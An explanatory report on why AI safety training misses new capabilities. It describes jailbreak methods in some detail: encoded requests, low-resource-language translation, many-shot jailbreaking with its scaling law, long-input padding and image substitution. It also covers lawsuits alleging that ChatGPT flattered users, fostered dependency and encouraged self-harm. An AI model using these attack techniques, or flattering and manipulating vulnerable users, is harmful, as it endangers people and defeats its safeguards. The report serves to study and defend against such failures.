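# When new AI capabilities outrun safety training

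## How safety training can miss what a model is able to do

Safety training is the part of an AI model's training meant to make it refuse harmful requests and act within limits. It uses a finite set of examples, which for the first chatbots were mostly typed questions with typed answers. Since 2023, the leading language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by training on it, have become able to take in far longer inputs, handle images and voice, control other software, and work for hours without supervision. Each new ability puts a model in situations that its safety examples may not have included, and in several documented cases the model behaved less safely there than in ordinary conversation. The size of the lapse and the remedy differ from case to case, but the lapses share a cause in how developers build models.

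### The stages of training

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the public internet. Predicting text well requires grammar and facts, but skill in translation, programming and unusual formats also helps, so the model learns skills that its developer never asked for and may not know about. After pretraining, the model does not yet consistently answer questions or decline to answer them.

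Fine-tuning teaches a model to answer requests by training it on examples of requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes answers, a rater scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. At first, the raters were people, and developers used their comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers in bulk. In later methods, an AI model rates the answers according to written principles. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a variant that first trains the model on the text of the safety rules and on worked examples of reasoning from them. A reward model with access to the same rules then scores the model's answers.

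Safety training usually makes up a share of the examples and ratings in these later stages. Few developers publish that share, but an exception is *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the model's training mix, which has 2.1 million fine-tuning examples, followed by 150,000 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. CoCoNot, one of the safety sets, contributes 10,957 of the fine-tuning examples, compared with 227,579 for tool use and 186,345 for Python algorithms. CoCoNot is only part of the safety data, so these figures give an idea of the scale but not an overall percentage.

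The imbalance has practical causes. Software can gather pretraining text in bulk, whereas a safety example needs a harmful request, a rule that settles the right response, and an answer that follows the rule. OpenAI describes the heavy dependence on human-labelled data as a major challenge of standard safety training, and its own method generates the examples automatically. Developers also write examples for the uses they have in mind, which for years meant text chat in English. In December 2025, *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) still described the safety training of language models as predominantly centred on English. Refusal examples also have a drawback, because they can teach a model to refuse harmless requests.

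According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an international panel of scientists finds that improvements in capability come increasingly from post-training, meaning everything after pretraining. It has therefore become less accurate to say that pretraining gives a model its abilities and the later stages restrain it. The Olmo 3 mix, for example, includes examples of tool use. A model may now learn to operate software in the same stage in which it learns to refuse, and its ability to operate software can outgrow its training in refusal. This should make some gaps easier to anticipate, because a developer that has deliberately trained an ability at least knows the model has it.

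### Coverage, and what can be missing

The training distribution is the range of situations, formats and tasks that the training examples come from. Coverage is how far safety training produces safe behaviour in the situations a model can now meet, whether through direct examples or through generalization from them. Most coverage comes from generalization, since nobody writes a separate refusal for every poison. A coverage gap is a setting in which the model is capable but behaves much less safely than in the settings it was trained on. A model that cannot do anything useful in a setting has no gap there, however few safety examples it was trained on.

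Two recent OpenAI studies got different results on how far good behaviour generalizes. In June 2026 OpenAI researchers tested whether reinforcement learning toward beneficial traits in one domain, such as health, would improve behaviour in others. They mixed a small share of this data into the usual training, and the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks for problems such as deception and sycophancy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models broadly safer and harder to manipulate*. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result for another method, extra training on documents chosen to make one version of a model better behaved and another worse. The two versions behaved differently in tests close to the training material but scored about the same in chat tests. When they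 were tested as agents, which pursue a task through repeated steps and commands to other software, neither differed from a model that had skipped the extra training. Because the methods differ, both results can be right, and together they make it unsafe to assume that good behaviour always transfers or that it never does.

When a model behaves badly in a new setting, its developer may have lacked training examples, tests, or safeguards around the model for that setting. The developer can write missing examples, but without tests, nobody knows whether the model is safe. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives a small example of missing tests. It covers models that sort content according to a written safety policy. OpenAI measured the models' general knowledge in 14 languages and noted that the scores do not directly assess that sorting task. The scores show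 that the models are capable in those languages, but give little evidence of how well they apply a safety policy in them.

Safeguards around the model include filters on its inputs and outputs, standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation, and monitoring after release. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining these layers with training so that the failure of one does less damage. The layers also make it harder to measure how well the training works, because a finished product's good score may come from the training or from a filter that catches what the training missed. Someone who reaches the model without the filter gets a model with only its safety training.

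### Two ways for safety training to fail

The vocabulary for this problem comes largely from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). *Jailbroken* proposes two failure modes to explain why "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model to do what it was trained not to do, still worked on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 after both companies had trained against them.

Competing objectives arise when an input brings a model's training to refuse harmful requests into conflict with its training to continue text plausibly or follow instructions. In one experiment, researchers added instructions about the form of the answer that ruled out the usual wording of a refusal, and GPT-4 complied with 25% of a set of harmful requests. When they reversed those instructions, it complied with none. The refusal training covered these requests, but another part of the training outweighed it.

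Mismatched generalization, the mechanism behind a coverage gap, occurs when pretraining and instruction-following extend to some kind of input but safety training does not. The model then responds, in the paper's words, "without safety considerations". Nothing has to outweigh the model's tendency to refuse, because the input never triggers it.

The two failures call for different remedies. Wei and colleagues attribute competing objectives to the training objective itself, which trades safety off against other goals no matter how much data the developer adds. Mismatched generalization, by contrast, should shrink if the developer extends safety training to the new domain. The strongest attacks in the study exploited both failures, and the success rate of such an attack alone does not show how much each contributed.

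### The Base64 experiment

The clearest demonstration used Base64, a standard encoding that represents any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, so the developers already knew the subject matter. They changed only the way they asked, and labelled every response by hand as compliance, refusal or unclear.

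| Model | Plain text | Encoded request | Encoded request that also asks for an encoded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% complied | 0% complied, 100% unclear | 3% complied, 91% unclear |
| GPT-4 | 3% complied | 16% complied, 3% unclear | 34% complied, 0% unclear |
| Claude v1.3 | 0% complied | 3% complied, 3% unclear | 38% complied, 6% unclear |

GPT-3.5 could not read the encoding. It failed on a harmless encoded question as well, so its low compliance was not due to safety training. GPT-4 could read it, and complied with 11 of the 32 requests in the strongest version, compared with 1 of 32 in plain text. Nobody had removed a safeguard between the two models; the new ability alone opened the gap. Yet GPT-4 was the safer model by OpenAI's own measure, responding to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

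The size of the effect is uncertain because the test used 32 requests, so each one is worth about three percentage points. The 34% figure also depends on asking for an encoded answer, as does nearly the whole effect for Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues think this is because the opening of an answer affects whether the model goes on to refuse, which is close to what happens under competing objectives. GPT-4 still refused about two thirds of the requests in the strongest version, so its safety training had carried over, though less reliably, to a format it had probably never included.

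*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* argues for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that runs on a weaker model cannot flag an encoded request it cannot read. The paper also argues that scaling alone will not close the gap, because a larger model gains more abilities that safety training needs to cover. For example, GPT-4 mostly failed to follow requests written in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, and gave unclear responses 62% of the time, but the paper expects that a successor might be able to follow them.

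More recent evidence also indicates that size alone does not make a model safe. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports unsafe rates for Google's Gemma 3 family of 6.2% at 1 billion parameters, 8.6% at 4 billion, 15.6% at 12 billion and 14.5% at 27 billion. The larger model tended to open with an ethical disclaimer and then supply the harmful content in full. However, the published example is in ordinary English, so it is poor evidence for mismatched generalization in particular. Larger models are also not always less safe, since the role-play attacks that Wei and colleagues tried worked better on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4.

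The gap for encodings has since nearly closed. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) tried Base64 on a later version of GPT-4 with a different set of 520 requests, and only one succeeded (0.19%). They suspected that OpenAI had added a specific defence. In December 2024 OpenAI published a sample in which o1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, received a harmful request in ROT13, decoded it, compared it with the safety rules and refused. The decoding ability that had worried Wei and colleagues helped the model recognize the harmful request. This is one chosen sample, but OpenAI reports that the method generalizes well to situations unlike anything in the safety training. By June 2026, fixed disguises, including encodings, succeeded in at most 0.2% of attempts against two Anthropic models, according to Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak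 Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), although attacks that adapt to each refusal did better.

Training a model to resist one kind of attack may do little to protect it from others. Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role play, and every role-play attack in the 2023 study failed on it. It even refused a harmless question asked in a role-play format. But for each of the study's 32 requests, at least one of the other attacks worked.

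### Languages

Languages matter to more users than encodings do. Yong and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-4 on which Base64 had failed, machine-translating their 520 English requests into twelve languages and translating the answers back. The model complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but with 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. The paper's headline figure of 79% is higher because it counts a request as successful if any one of four less common languages worked. By the same generous measure, four widely used languages, including Mandarin and Arabic, reached 11%.

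As with GPT-3.5, the unclear answers suggest that a model must understand a harmful request before it can comply. In Guarani, GPT-4 complied with only 16% of requests, and 66% of its responses were unclear, often because it merely identified the language or translated the request. The danger was greatest in languages that GPT-4 understood well enough to help but to which its refusals had not carried over. "Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4" calls this mismatched generalization. The paper acknowledges that it shows how the safeguard fails but not why, since OpenAI had not disclosed how the model learned these languages.

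Developers' reports from 2025 and 2026 suggest a much smaller problem, though developers measured it unevenly. In the broadest test, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek scored models for safety in 50 languages. R1 earned 74.2% of the possible points alone and 85.9% with the company's outside risk controls, so the controls added nearly twelve points that training did not supply. DeepSeek considers a language high-risk for a model if the model scores below 60 points in it. R1 alone had no high-risk languages, while OpenAI's GPT-4o had two.

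Refusals can also be weaker in a language with plenty of training text, such as English. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's models produce harmful content more readily in English than in Chinese, and the survey *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) puts the average difference in attack success at 21.7%. A plausible explanation is that refusals hold best in the language on which a developer concentrated its safety work.

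Public bodies have begun to test safeguards across languages themselves. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government institutes from Singapore, Japan, the United Kingdom and elsewhere tested two older open models in ten languages. Safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though within about 10 to 15% of it, and this was true of Mandarin and Japanese as well as Kiswahili. In several languages the models gave a warning and then some of the harmful instructions anyway. Most results come from a single run, and the institutes call them indicative.

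Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) covers harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The model responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time when testers reached it directly, and 99.53% on claude.ai, where standing instructions accompany each conversation. Both figures pool all seven languages, so they could hide a weakness in one of them, and none of the seven is nearly as short of data as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. The gap of 2023 may well have closed in this model, but these figures are not enough to tell whether it has.

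Adding training examples in the missing languages can backfire. Zhang and colleagues trained models on another model's responses to strengthen refusals across languages, and found that this made the models less safe.

### Three tests for a case

A model can misbehave in a new setting for many reasons, so calling every such failure a coverage gap would make the term meaningless. Three questions help distinguish coverage gaps from other failures. Could people actually use the capability? Is there evidence that safety training did not cover the setting? Did anyone compare the model's behaviour in the old and new settings, ideally with the same requests?

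Base64 and the less common languages are good examples because people could readily use them and researchers compared them directly with plain English. Anyone with access to GPT-4 could write to it in Zulu, and the researchers sent it the same requests in English and in encoded or translated form. The Gemma 3 figures compare models of different sizes, not different settings, so they cannot establish a gap of this kind. Anthropic's pooled language figure cannot either, because it does not compare languages.

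Evidence about the training itself is the hardest to get. Wei and colleagues admit that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly because the models were proprietary, and little has changed since. Anthropic lists the broad kinds of data source used to train Fable 5.1 and says that post-training aimed at the values in its published constitution, but it doesn't break down the safety examples. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* lists the training data and methods of the preceding models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as undisclosed. Anthropic's admission about the chat-based data behind Claude 4 is a rare exception.

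Outsiders tend to infer from a model's bad behaviour that its safety training lacked the relevant examples. This risks circular reasoning, because competing objectives can produce the same behaviour in a setting that the training did include. The inference is stronger if the model complies with a request only in the new format, and stronger still if adding examples in that format restores the refusals. A developer's statement about what the training contained is better evidence than either.

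## Long inputs and long conversations

The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, including the conversation so far, any attached documents and the developer's standing instructions. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the window held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, roughly a long essay. By April 2024 some models could take in a million or more, roughly several long novels, and in 2025 xAI's Grok 4 Fast accepted two million. Longer windows let people ask about a whole codebase or keep one conversation going for weeks. They also let a model receive inputs hundreds of times longer than most early safety examples. Researchers first documented the risk through a deliberate attack, and OpenAI later acknowledged that safeguards can also weaken when nobody is attacking the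 model.

### Examples that override safety training

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the input, without further training. For example, a model given a list of English words with their French translations will translate the next word. Researchers call this in-context learning, and a longer context window leaves room for more examples. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used this ability against safety training. They filled an input with an invented conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful request after another, then added a new harmful request at the end.

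Five such examples had no effect on Anthropic's Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. The tests covered requests for harmful help, yes-or-no questions that probe for traits such as psychopathy, and harmless questions that the examples taught the model to answer with insults. The success rate on requests for harmful help was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens. About 128 examples were enough to get malign answers to the personality questions from all five models compared, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral AI.

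The examples did not have to match the final request. Claude 2.0 gave deceptive help after examples from every harmful category except deception, but examples from the discrimination category alone failed. An attacker who lacks examples of one kind of harmful answer can therefore use a varied set of others. The basic attack required the programming interface that software developers use, because ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert invented turns into a conversation. Someone chatting in an app was therefore unlikely to discover it by accident.

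### A power law for the attack

As the number of examples grew, the attack became stronger along a regular curve, which Anil and colleagues describe with this equation:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C·n^(−α) + K

P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer after n examples, and E is an average over many requests and sets of examples. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the minus sign makes the left side zero or more. The left side is zero when the harmful answer is certain and rises as that answer becomes less likely, so a developer wants a high value. C sets the starting level, and if K is zero, it equals the value after one example. The exponent α determines how quickly the value falls as examples accumulate. K is a floor that the value approaches but never reaches. If K is zero, the relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic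 scales, and α determines its steepness.

These probabilities show a growing risk before any harmful answer turns up in a sample, so the researchers could use them to estimate how long an input would have to be for an attack to succeed. This is one of several ways to forecast a gap in safety training.

Anil and colleagues then tracked C and α while Claude models went through standard fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both raised C, but neither lowered α. The models became safer at any given length, but adding examples weakened their resistance as fast as before.

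In an illustration with invented numbers, K is 0 and α is 0.5, so the right side of the equation is C divided by the square root of n. If training doubles C, an attacker needs four times as many examples to get back to the same value. The table sets C at 4 before the training and 8 after it. It also assumes about 125 tokens per example, in line with the estimate in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) that 256 examples take about 32,000 tokens.

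| Examples | Approximate length in tokens | Chance of the harmful answer, C = 4 | Chance of the harmful answer, C = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 32 | 4,000 | 49% | 24% |
| 128 | 16,000 | 70% | 49% |
| 512 | 64,000 | 84% | 70% |

A developer who tested only short inputs would see the chance fall from 1.8% to 0.03% and might consider the problem solved. At 32 examples, which fill a 4,000-token window, the training still halves the chance. At 128 examples, the chance is back to 49%. Those examples would not have fit in a typical window of early 2023, but they take up less than 2% of a million-token window. The training's benefit therefore depends on the length of the window, which a developer may extend long after training ends.

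Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a larger α, so they needed fewer examples to reach the same chance of a harmful answer. In the illustration, raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 with C at 8 would cut the number of examples needed for a 49% chance from 128 to about 57. Anil and colleagues attribute the pattern to larger models' better in-context learning. Performance on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, followed the same kind of law, which suggests that the attack relies on the same ability that makes long inputs useful. Suppressing that ability altogether would stop the attack but also remove the benefit of long inputs.

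This makes many-shot jailbreaking hard to assign to either of the two failure modes of Wei and colleagues, because it resembles both. The model refused these requests after five examples, so something in the longer input outweighed its learned refusal, as happens with competing objectives. But safety training worked on short inputs and failed on long ones, as mismatched generalization predicts. The attack also seemed to become more effective when the researchers changed the labels that mark who is speaking in the invented conversation. This may be another case of mismatched generalization, since the safety examples had not used those labels.

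### What the defences achieved

Anil and colleagues tried several defences, including training models specifically to resist the attack. They fine-tuned a model on safe responses to attacks with up to ten examples, then tested it on attacks with up to 30. In a separate experiment on a smaller Claude 2.0 model, they included attacks with up to ten examples in reinforcement learning that penalized harmful answers. Both methods raised C again and left α largely unchanged. Anthropic summarized the result by saying that this kind of training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

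Changing the input before it reached the model worked better. The researchers tested two ways of doing this against attacks with 205 examples, which succeeded 61% of the time when undefended. Adding demonstrations of refusal at the start of the input reduced that to 54%, and putting written warnings before and after the input reduced it to 2%. They had not yet measured how much the warnings would harm ordinary use. A shorter context window would also block the attack, but users would lose the benefits of long inputs. Anthropic briefed other developers before it published the work in April 2024, and said it had added some mitigations to its own systems.

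A later experiment gives more reason for optimism about training. Ackerman and Panickssery, who also co-wrote the 2024 study, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on about 4,000 examples, which included both attacks met with safe responses and ordinary conversations. They also tested a filter that removes the special markers separating the user's turns from the assistant's, so that an attacker has to imitate them. After fine-tuning, the likelihood of a harmful answer rose much more slowly as the number of examples in the prompt increased, and on some datasets it stopped rising. Attacks with 48 examples, which had often succeeded before, almost never worked. Combining fine-tuning with the filter was most effective, and the fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original did.

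The two studies seem to contradict each other on whether fine-tuning can change α, but they used different training data. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with at most ten examples and tested on longer ones. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with 8 to 65 examples and tested with no more than 48, so their tests mostly fell within the training range. This might explain their better result, although the models and datasets also differed and neither study isolated the effect of length. Llama's window in their experiment was 8,192 tokens. On one dataset the curve still sloped towards harmful answers, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that an attack would begin to work at about 256 examples, in a window four times as long. Training on longer attacks would presumably raise that number, but developers would have to extend the safety data whenever the window grows.

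### Long inputs without harmful examples

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested whether many-shot attacks need harmful examples. They gave open models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, filled with harmful exchanges, harmless exchanges, ordinary prose or meaningless placeholder text. Each input ended with one of 50 requests that the models had refused when asked directly. On the Llama models, harmless exchanges worked at least as well as harmful ones, and even meaningless text weakened refusals. The length of the input mattered more than the number of examples in it.

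Most of these experiments also began with an instruction meant to undermine the model's safety training, so they do not show that a long document alone makes a model dangerous. With a safe instruction, the models generally resisted, although their resistance weakened near the maximum length. Attack success typically peaked at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell, and rose again close to the limit. These results are difficult to compare directly with the power law because Kim and colleagues counted harmful responses, whereas the power law describes the probability of particular answers.

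Kim and colleagues' comparison of Llama 3.1 before and after instruction training bears more directly on coverage. The untuned 8-billion-parameter model was vulnerable to harmful examples but held up well when the input contained harmless ones. The instruction-trained model, which Meta had trained to resist many-shot attacks, did better against harmful examples but worse against harmless ones. They say the reversal needs further investigation. The model may have learned to recognize a long run of harmful exchanges as an attack without learning to keep refusing after a long run of anything else.

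Agents add another complication because they may have to read a lot of material before acting. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested four models on AgentHarm, a set of harmful multi-step tasks that use simulated tools, along with harmless tasks for comparison. They padded the tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of material such as random tokens, fiction or encyclopedia articles. Most of the results below come from tests with random tokens placed after the task.

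Adding padding to the input could raise or lower a model's refusal rate. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model in its series, refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused less as the padding grew, though the paper reports its rate at 200,000 tokens as about 10% in the summary and as half the original rate in the results. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length tested.

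### Telling lost safety from lost competence

The models also got worse at the tasks themselves, which makes the refusal rates hard to interpret. With 200,000 tokens of padding, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast refused less often, but its score on harmless tasks fell to zero. That points to a lack of ability, as with GPT-3.5 and Base64, rather than a coverage gap.

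GPT-4.1-nano, by contrast, refused more often when inputs were long, which would look like an improvement in safety if refusal rate were the only measure. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals, and they question how useful the refusal rate is as a measure of safety. A model may decline a task because it has lost track of it. It may also refuse only after gathering information or using a tool, and the researchers found a small share of these delayed refusals.

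Comparing matched harmful and harmless tasks can help separate the explanations. A model has lost some safety if it succeeds at more harmful tasks while doing as well as before on harmless ones. If it does worse on both, it has mainly lost competence, whether its refusals rise or fall. Of the four models, DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to showing lost safety. With padding of up to 50,000 tokens, its scores on harmful tasks rose and its refusals fell slightly. Its scores on harmless tasks dropped by only ten points even with the longest padding. The effect was small, and refusals jumped again near the model's context limit.

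These figures come from the easiest AgentHarm tasks, which include detailed instructions and a hint about which tool to use first. The researchers also accessed the models through commercial services that may have added filters, so some refusals could have come from those filters rather than the models.

Many-shot jailbreaking is clearly a loss of safety rather than a general decline in ability. As the examples accumulated, Claude 2.0 became better at learning from its input, and it gave coherent harmful answers that it had refused to give with shorter inputs. The studies of padding are weaker evidence of a gap in what safety training covers, because a long and partly meaningless input can make a model worse at everything. An agent that loses track of its instructions during hours of work may show the same general decline.

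### OpenAI's statements on long conversations

A long conversation with a chatbot grows one message at a time, usually without invented turns or random padding, and the model's earlier replies become part of its input. On 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent, but after many messages give an answer that its training was meant to prevent.

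This account comes from the developer and compares short conversations with long ones, but it gives no failure rate or explanation. One possible cause, suggested by research on in-context learning, is that a model's earlier replies act as examples for its later ones, so that one overly agreeable answer makes another more likely. Another possible cause is that safety training contained too few long conversations. OpenAI also described a separate failure outside the model, in which the filter meant to block harmful responses sometimes underestimated their severity.

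In October 2025, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that it had updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, with advice from more than 170 clinicians. It was also moving some sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. OpenAI built a set of long conversations from realistic scenarios, chosen because they were likely to go wrong, and estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in longer conversations. In a separate set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, 91% of the updated model's responses met OpenAI's standard, compared with 77% for the previous version of GPT-5.

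OpenAI chose the cases because they were difficult, so the 95% figure does not mean that one in twenty ordinary conversations goes wrong. The 95% and 91% figures come from different tests, so comparing them does not show that the model is safer in long conversations. OpenAI also designed the tests, wrote the standard and used automated graders for much of the scoring. Clinicians who judged responses independently agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so the standard leaves room for dispute.

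Even a rare failure could affect many people. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. In August 2025 it claimed more than 700 million weekly users, so that would be about a million people a week. The model may respond as intended in most of those conversations, and the figures don't measure how many of them are long.

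A request can look harmless by itself but alarming in light of something the user wrote much earlier, and a model that judges each message separately will miss the connection. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a May 2026 update that trained ChatGPT to recognize warning signs that build up over a conversation. A separate model also writes short, temporary notes about serious safety concerns, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations. In tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

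OpenAI does not give the starting rates behind these percentages. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% of responses or from 60% to 90%, and the model would be far more dependable in the second case. OpenAI still needed to do further work seven months after the 95% estimate, which suggests that the October tests did not cover the whole problem. OpenAI calls recognizing risk that emerges over time "a difficult, long-term challenge".

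### The lawsuits

OpenAI published its August 2025 statement on the same day that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April, sued the company in San Francisco. They allege that the chatbot advised him on suicide and that OpenAI rushed its product to market (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*).

OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November. The company called the death a tragedy but said that a full reading of the chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused it (Claims Journal, 2025). Its lawyers wrote that Raine had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had told him more than 100 times to seek help. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that they also argued he had broken the terms of use and deliberately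 worked around the safeguards. His family disputes this and accuses OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o, the model he used, despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter.

The number of referrals does not show whether the safeguards weakened, because a long history could contain many correct referrals as well as serious failures. In August, OpenAI described a chatbot that refers someone to help early in a conversation and fails later. To determine whether that happened here, a court would need to see the order of the messages and how the chatbot responded to similar ones at different points. If Raine did disguise his intentions, a failure might also have resulted from a deception that could have worked in a short conversation.

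Other families and users brought similar cases. In February 2026 a judge joined twelve of them in a single proceeding with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). OpenAI supported joining the cases, while Raine's father and the plaintiff in one other case opposed it. The order deals with how the courts will manage the cases and makes no finding about what ChatGPT did or whether it caused harm. In August 2026 another judge took a further procedural step by appointing lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

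In the petition to join the cases, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependency. They point to its memory for personal details, its human-like manner, and its tendency to affirm users' emotions and encourage further conversation. They also allege that it often fails to recognize acute distress or delusions. If the claims about design are right, the cause may have been training that rewarded agreeableness, which is closer to competing objectives than to a lack of long conversations in the safety data. Both could have contributed, since a longer conversation gives an agreeable model more chances to reinforce a harmful belief.

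Some suits concern harm to other people. One involves a former technology worker who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI tried and failed to stop the case, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In Florida, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

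State governments joined the litigation in 2026, beginning with Florida in June. On 14 October the attorneys general of eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits. Their main allegation is that OpenAI presented its products as safe when they were harmful, especially to children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and promoted, assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also accuse OpenAI of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent.

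OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", citing parental controls and reminders to take breaks. It also said that no system can be perfect and that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states' consumer-protection claims depend largely on what OpenAI told the public, so a court could decide them without determining why the safeguards failed in any particular conversation. The coordinated California cases are more likely to produce evidence about those failures. The plaintiffs there expect to examine terabytes of electronic records, which experts could use to compare ChatGPT's early and late responses to the same person.

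## Images and voice

A model trained on written safety examples may refuse a typed request but accept the same request when part of it is in a photograph or spoken aloud, because images and audio differ in form from those examples. OpenAI measured this risk before it released image input for GPT-4 in 2023 and a voice mode for GPT-4o in 2024. When xAI added an image-editing button to its chatbot Grok in December 2025, the public found out within days of the release how it would alter photographs of real people.

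### Why a picture may not trigger a refusal

A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers and does its calculations on those lists. To add image input, developers use an encoder, a network that turns patches of a picture into lists of the same kind, and train the model on pictures paired with text. The model can then answer a question about a photograph much as it would about a paragraph. Developers can add sound input in much the same way.

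Developers give many open models the ability to process images by attaching an encoder to a language model that has already had its safety training. The model learned its refusals from text, and the later training on images may contain few harmful requests. OpenAI instead trained GPT-4o as a single network on text, images and sound together, according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). Joint training probably helps the network connect a picture of a knife with the word "knife", but refusals learned from text still may not extend to images.

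Researchers can look inside a model for the connection between recognizing harmful content and refusing it. When a model reads harmful text, its internal activations tend to shift along what is called a refusal direction, and the model then declines. A picture with the same meaning may cause the same shift, a weaker one or none. If the model understands the picture but the shift does not occur, this is an example of mismatched generalization.

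*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports that refusal directions found in text carry over to other inputs, though unevenly across models and across layers within a model. Strengthening these directions without any correction made models refuse harmless images too, because images also shift a model's internal activations in other ways. After the researchers corrected for that shift, strengthening the directions made several families of models safer with both images and video. This worked as well as or better than methods that retrain the model, and it needed no safety examples containing images. Much of what these models needed in order to refuse was therefore already present, but images did not activate it reliably. The method relies on the model having learned to refuse in text, and it may work less well if those refusals are weak.

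### GPT-4's image input

OpenAI finished training GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, in 2022 but did not make it broadly available until September 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes the testing done in between. From March 2023, nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tried the model through Be My Eyes, which makes tools for visually impaired users, and by September that group had grown to 16,000. More than a thousand other testers used the model over three months. OpenAI studied samples of their requests from July and August, especially attempts to identify people, get medical advice and solve the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

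OpenAI tested whether pictures could get around existing refusals by converting harmful text requests. In one test, it turned a large set of known jailbreaks into screenshots, which kept the wording but made the model read it from an image. In another, it replaced up to two words in a request with pictures, such as a knife for "kill", so that the model had to combine words and pictures to understand the request. Both tests started from requests with a known result in text, so OpenAI could compare that result with the new one.

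GPT-4V refused harmful typed requests as reliably as the text-only GPT-4. OpenAI added safety training for images by having GPT-4 pick out the most harmful phrases in existing text examples, replacing those phrases with images from the web, and having people discard the poor matches. After this training, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice in OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI says refusals improved significantly between the early version and the released one, and credits the extra data, general safety progress, and safeguards around the model.

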